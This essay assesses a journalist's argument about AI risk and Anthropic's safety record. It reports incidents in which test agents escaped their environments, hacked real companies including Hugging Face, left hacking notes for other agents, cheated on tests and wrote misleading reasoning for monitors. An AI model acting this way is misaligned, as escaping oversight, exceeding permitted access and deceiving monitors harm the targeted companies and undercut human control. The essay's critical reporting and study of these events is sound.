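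These would be serious crimes, but far less than human extinction. Despite the headline, Wong hadn't adopted the doomers' forecast. The main change since 2025 was that models had broken into real companies, whereas the most alarming behavior in the earlier article came from invented scenarios.

The third premise soon needed correcting. Wong had written that OpenAI's models colluded for months "undetected by their maker". Two weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping the test environment in late May and let the test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a similar account. Wong could hardly have known this on August 12. The correction makes OpenAI look more careless and its models slightly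 easier to control, because a firm rule about when to stop a test might have prevented the breach.

Anthropic's account also complicates Wong's statement that its models had "broken out" of internal systems. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. Claude mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior departs from what its makers intend.

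That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, but the company also published details that weaken its case. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5, a newer model, considered in its reasoning that it might be on the real internet, then dismissed the possibility. Only the newest, an unreleased research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

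One would expect this pattern if better models were easier to control, contrary to Russell's fear. But Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents, and OpenAI's experience supports Russell's fear, since the models that reached Hugging Face included one more capable than any OpenAI had released. Russell's argument is still a reasonable guide to what companies should have to prove, even if it turns out to be wrong about how models develop.

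Anthropic's incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Jason Hausenloy told Wong that companies must not make "a single mistake" as agents get stronger. That rate is far too high by his standard, given how many tests the companies run. But the standard only makes sense if one mistake could be irreversible, and none of these incidents was. Doomers and skeptics disagree mostly about whether a later one could be.

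### Did the agents conspire?

Wong's fourth premise is the most frightening and has the least evidence. Alexander Meinke pointed out that an agent doesn't improve its own score by leaving hacking tips for other agents, and suggested that training may have taught models to care about what the group achieves. If so, companies couldn't trust AI models to monitor one another. Wong added that none of OpenAI's agents had warned the staff. But he called the idea that agents could collectively undermine human directions "speculation", though better grounded than a year earlier.

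A more ordinary explanation for the agents' silence is that their training hadn't rewarded reporting. OpenAI's evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and a program with that focus might not report anything without such training. This explanation fits the notes less well, though agents that have learned to split up work might write notes out of habit. Researchers could test Meinke's suggestion by checking whether models still help other agents when doing so lowers their own scores.

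Some writers objected to describing the agents in human terms at all. They criticized a popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had written of "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed a complaint by Anil Seth, who writes about AI and consciousness. Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that companies needed much better test environments.

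The same complaint applies to Wong's words "colluded" and "conspiring," although Wong wrote that none of this requires a conscious AI. The wording makes little difference to most of Wong's argument, since Hugging Face lost control of its data regardless of what the agents intended. It matters more for the prediction that AI monitors will cover for other AIs, because that depends on what the models are trying to do.

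### The decoy argument returns

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, called some people's belief that the Hugging Face breach was a marketing stunt "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice the attack for several days and had to deal with law enforcement. Hugging Face had also disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), British government researchers, who have no AI products to sell, were among those who reported that models had tried to cheat on hacking tests by leaving them.

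A better version of the 2023 argument accepts that the breach happened but disputes what it means. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called "machines gone rogue" the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. Khlaaf works at the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded.

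This objection is stronger than it was in 2023 because it no longer depends on AI failing to improve. People who blame the machines may place less blame on the company that ran the test. On August 17, Wong discussed the article for 41 minutes on WNYC, which titled the segment *When AI Models Go Rogue* but described its subject as mistakes that companies had made. Wong's article has some of the same mixed framing, though he blames companies that "barreled ahead" before they understood what they were building.

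### A skeptic and a convert

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks AI companies are dangerous because they believe in superintelligence, which he considers far beyond their reach. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he compared OpenAI's test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest before it crashed. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but still wants governments to intervene because he doubts that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will ever be careful.

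Newport accepts Wong's 2025 conclusion but rejects the doomers' forecast. His confidence about superintelligence is less convincing. He says it is "many, many key technical innovations away" but doesn't name them, and the experts who told Wong in 2023 that AI wouldn't progress much were soon proved wrong.

Newport and Wong mostly agree that OpenAI was reckless, but would expect different things to happen next. Newport sees these harms as side effects of reckless experiments, in which case ordinary safety rules should largely end them. Wong's sources say the usual training method teaches models to get around obstacles. If so, more capable models will keep finding ways out of better test environments. The companies have promised to tighten their tests, so the number of escapes over the next year or two should help show which explanation is right, provided the companies report them.

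Newton ended up closer to the doomers. He had written that AI companies were flawed messengers, who could be accused of marketing and of trying to capture their regulators, but that people should still take their warnings seriously. Then in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 159 million views. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, admits that the post made little impression on him at first because he was so used to hearing such warnings.

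Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Newton notes that Hubinger was giving similar warnings in 2022, before Claude existed, so Anthropic's coming share sale can't be what prompted them. That is good evidence that Hubinger is sincere, but the estimate is still a personal judgment. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That admission deserves more weight than the percentage, because Hubinger is in a position to know and it doesn't obviously benefit Anthropic. Tegmark had told Wong much the same about the whole industry a year earlier.

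## Anthropic's claim to put safety first

Anthropic needs a good reason to keep building a technology that its own head of alignment science thinks could kill everyone. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety to win customers, as Wright (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*. Wong profiled Anthropic in January 2026 in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*. According to the subheading, the company "can't quite bring itself to slow down". Anthropic struck Wong as more sincere about safety than its rivals, but it was working at full speed on tools that it called dangerous.

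Anthropic denies that this is a contradiction. In its constitution for Claude, which Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, the company calls its position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the front. The bet could fail if Anthropic has less influence on its rivals than it hopes, or if it speeds up the field enough to cancel out the good it does. Either could happen even if the company is sincere, so Wong's favorable impression of its motives does little to settle whether the bet is a good one.

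### Do rivals follow?

Anthropic calls its influence on rivals the "race to the top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic publishes safety techniques other companies can adopt, and that its careful practices attract good recruits. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he writes then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

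Wong found mixed evidence for this claim. Rivals copied some safeguards. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released safety policies similar to the one Anthropic published in 2023. But research on chatbots that flatter their users did not prevent such chatbots from harming people.

The difference is probably that a safety policy takes fairly little effort to write, and a recruit can read it before choosing an employer. Flattery is harder to see from outside, and a company that removes it may lose users who enjoyed it. If that is right, the race to the top will spread easy, visible precautions much better than ones that hurt a company's business and are hard to see. That is a serious weakness if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, because the precautions that hurt business may be the ones that matter.

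By July 2026, few others in the industry seemed to be following Anthropic's lead. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes the company as isolated in nearly every major policy fight. It was the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Anthropic's example has had at least one apparent success since. In September, Amodei committed the company to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and later that month the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies advocated similar steps. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that summer may have influenced the accord more than Anthropic's example did.

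### Inside the factory

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared AI to a factory, which outsiders judge by what it produces. On this view, the public mainly needs good information about the finished models. Wong answered that governments have long regulated what happens inside factories. They had good reason to, since a factory can make good shirts and still burn down with its workers inside.

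Wong's answer became more persuasive over the summer, when models hacked other companies during tests. Some of those models were unreleased, so a regulator who inspected only finished products would have been too late to prevent those hacks.

Anthropic now seems largely to agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants the embedded evaluators to assess how a company trains its models as well as the models themselves. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In November an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility "starts in training".

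A company can give evaluators access without the public learning what they find. METR has been fairly critical in its reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

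Another problem was that Anthropic expressed more certainty in the public version of its August report than in the private one, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of slightly under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version.

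The missing caveat mattered because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. The public statement may therefore have been true, but it was more confident than the version Anthropic had written in private.

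METR worked much more closely with Anthropic on its broader assessment, published in November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that material was missing.

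Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, since a company worried about the speed of AI shouldn't publish instructions for going faster. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would remove the same material, so readers can't tell which motive mattered more. Amodei's race to the top relies partly on companies sharing detailed analyses of risk with the public, and Anthropic can safely share less of that analysis as more of the risk comes from AI-assisted research.

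### Does money bend principle?

Wong also raised Anthropic's pursuit of investment from the Persian Gulf. Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, which made taking money from Gulf monarchies awkward. He answered that Anthropic had made no commitment on the matter.

That is a good defense against a charge of breaking a promise, but a weaker answer to the worry that Anthropic compromises its principles when it needs money. A principle that binds a company only where it has made a formal commitment doesn't constrain it much. Amodei himself had warned that prospective investors in later funding rounds could gain "soft power" over the company, and had written that Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for concessions.

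Anthropic has held firm against at least one powerful customer. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's stand is better evidence of principle than any statement to a reporter, because it led to the blacklisting.

The pressure grew in November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the listing as a test of the company's founding commitment. Amodei promised afterward that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure".

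The new shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance. This protects Anthropic from impatient investors, but it also means few people could stop the founders if their judgment got worse.

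Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. A company with those obligations has to keep growing very quickly, and it grows by releasing new models. This could affect Anthropic's decisions without anyone there abandoning a principle, because each delay would look more expensive than the last.

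### Can a company slow down?

Staff members told Wong about delays they would prefer. Clark cited pressure from capital markets to explain why Anthropic didn't slow down, and Amodei suggested a pause of a few months in 2027. Clark had a point, since investors might well move their money to a faster rival. But Anthropic chose to depend on those markets, and its chief executive has since promised not to give in to their pressure.

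Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" when they hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

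Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. Models then were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers now have plenty of bad behavior to study, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz likewise concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't pace itself alone. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. So investors were investing in the process that Amodei had called his first concern six weeks earlier.

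Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that Anthropic designed might well preserve its lead. This is a strong argument for having governments write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules should be looser. Amodei himself says that much of the coordination he wants would need government support.

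METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate rests largely on an index of benchmark scores, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

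These figures support Wong's description of a company moving at full speed, though they can't show how fast Anthropic would have moved if it cared less about safety. But the company delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

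That delay shows that Anthropic can slow down voluntarily, but it is small compared with the speedup. A company that stopped for one month and worked at double speed for the other eleven would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 22 months. Protecting a model from theft is also good for business as well as safety, so the delay is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would wait for safety alone.

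### A threshold that doesn't stop anything

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change and further acceleration likely. The company said it made this decision "based on what we expect from future models". On November 9, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

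Acting on a forecast was the careful choice because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration will find out late. Anthropic warned in the first version of its prospectus, on October 26, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

Anthropic was less careful about telling people. It made the announcement in an amendment to its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in its newsroom or on its policy page. The amendment didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

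More important for Wong's argument, meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behavior by people and models, testing alignment more systematically and publishing reports for outside review. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

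Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills had more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

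The sources are anonymous and the report mostly treats the two companies together, so it doesn't establish how common these fears are at Anthropic. Still, in January staff talked to Wong about delays, and by November some people in the industry wanted to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson replied by citing delays to pre-training for the sake of security and saying that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which doesn't commit the company to doing either.

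### A harsher critique

Wong's Anthropic means well and is caught in a bind. Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that shares many of Anthropic's worries about AI, have concluded that its leaders can't be trusted. They make several charges:

- **The frontier.** Early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic wouldn't push AI capabilities forward. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account did so. Some employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment.
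- **The pause.** In October 2023 Anthropic's safety policy committed it to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions omit this, and the critics found no announcement of the change.
- **Silence.** Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and at least one signer says the terms barred him from mentioning the agreement. The company said it would not enforce them after a public complaint in 2024.
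- **Regulation.** Anthropic called for AI laws but sought to weaken California's SB 1047, which would have let the state act before a disaster happened. Lansing notes that it later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law.

The most damaging charge is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to plan for a pause, because anyone can compare the two documents. It also bears directly on Wong's question, since a company that had kept its finances ready for a pause could pause much more easily now than one that owes $800 billion for computing power. The charge about the frontier is weaker because it depends on what people understood from private conversations.

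The two accounts differ most in how they expect Anthropic to respond to binding rules. A sincere company caught in a race would welcome a law that slows everyone, while a company that uses safety as a brand would praise regulation but resist specific bills. Anthropic's response to SB 1047 looked more like branding, though it argued that the field was too young for such prescriptive rules. Its recent conduct looks more sincere. It has proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, and in November Amodei called for laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Wong's account therefore fits 2026 rather better, but the real test will be what Anthropic's lobbyists do once Congress has a bill with those limits.

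### The best case for staying in the race

If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would carry on. The world would gain little time and lose a leading company that gives evaluators access, gave up Pentagon business over surveillance and weapons, and is asking for limits on its own industry. Anthropic's safety researchers would also lose the most capable models to study. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Someone could reasonably wish that nobody were building this technology and still prefer Anthropic in the lead to whoever would replace it.

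This is a good argument against quitting, but a weaker one for going as fast as possible. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic could drop back a little, keep most of its influence and do less to speed up everyone else. Any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument for racing, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

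A lead helps with safety only if the company is willing to give some of it up when the danger is greatest. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI can turn out well without really arguing for it, which makes it hard to know what evidence would change his mind. In his essay, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This seems to conflict with the pause he suggested to Wong in January, unless he meant only that the whole world shouldn't stop. Anthropic could still pause for a few months in 2027 without waiting for anyone else.
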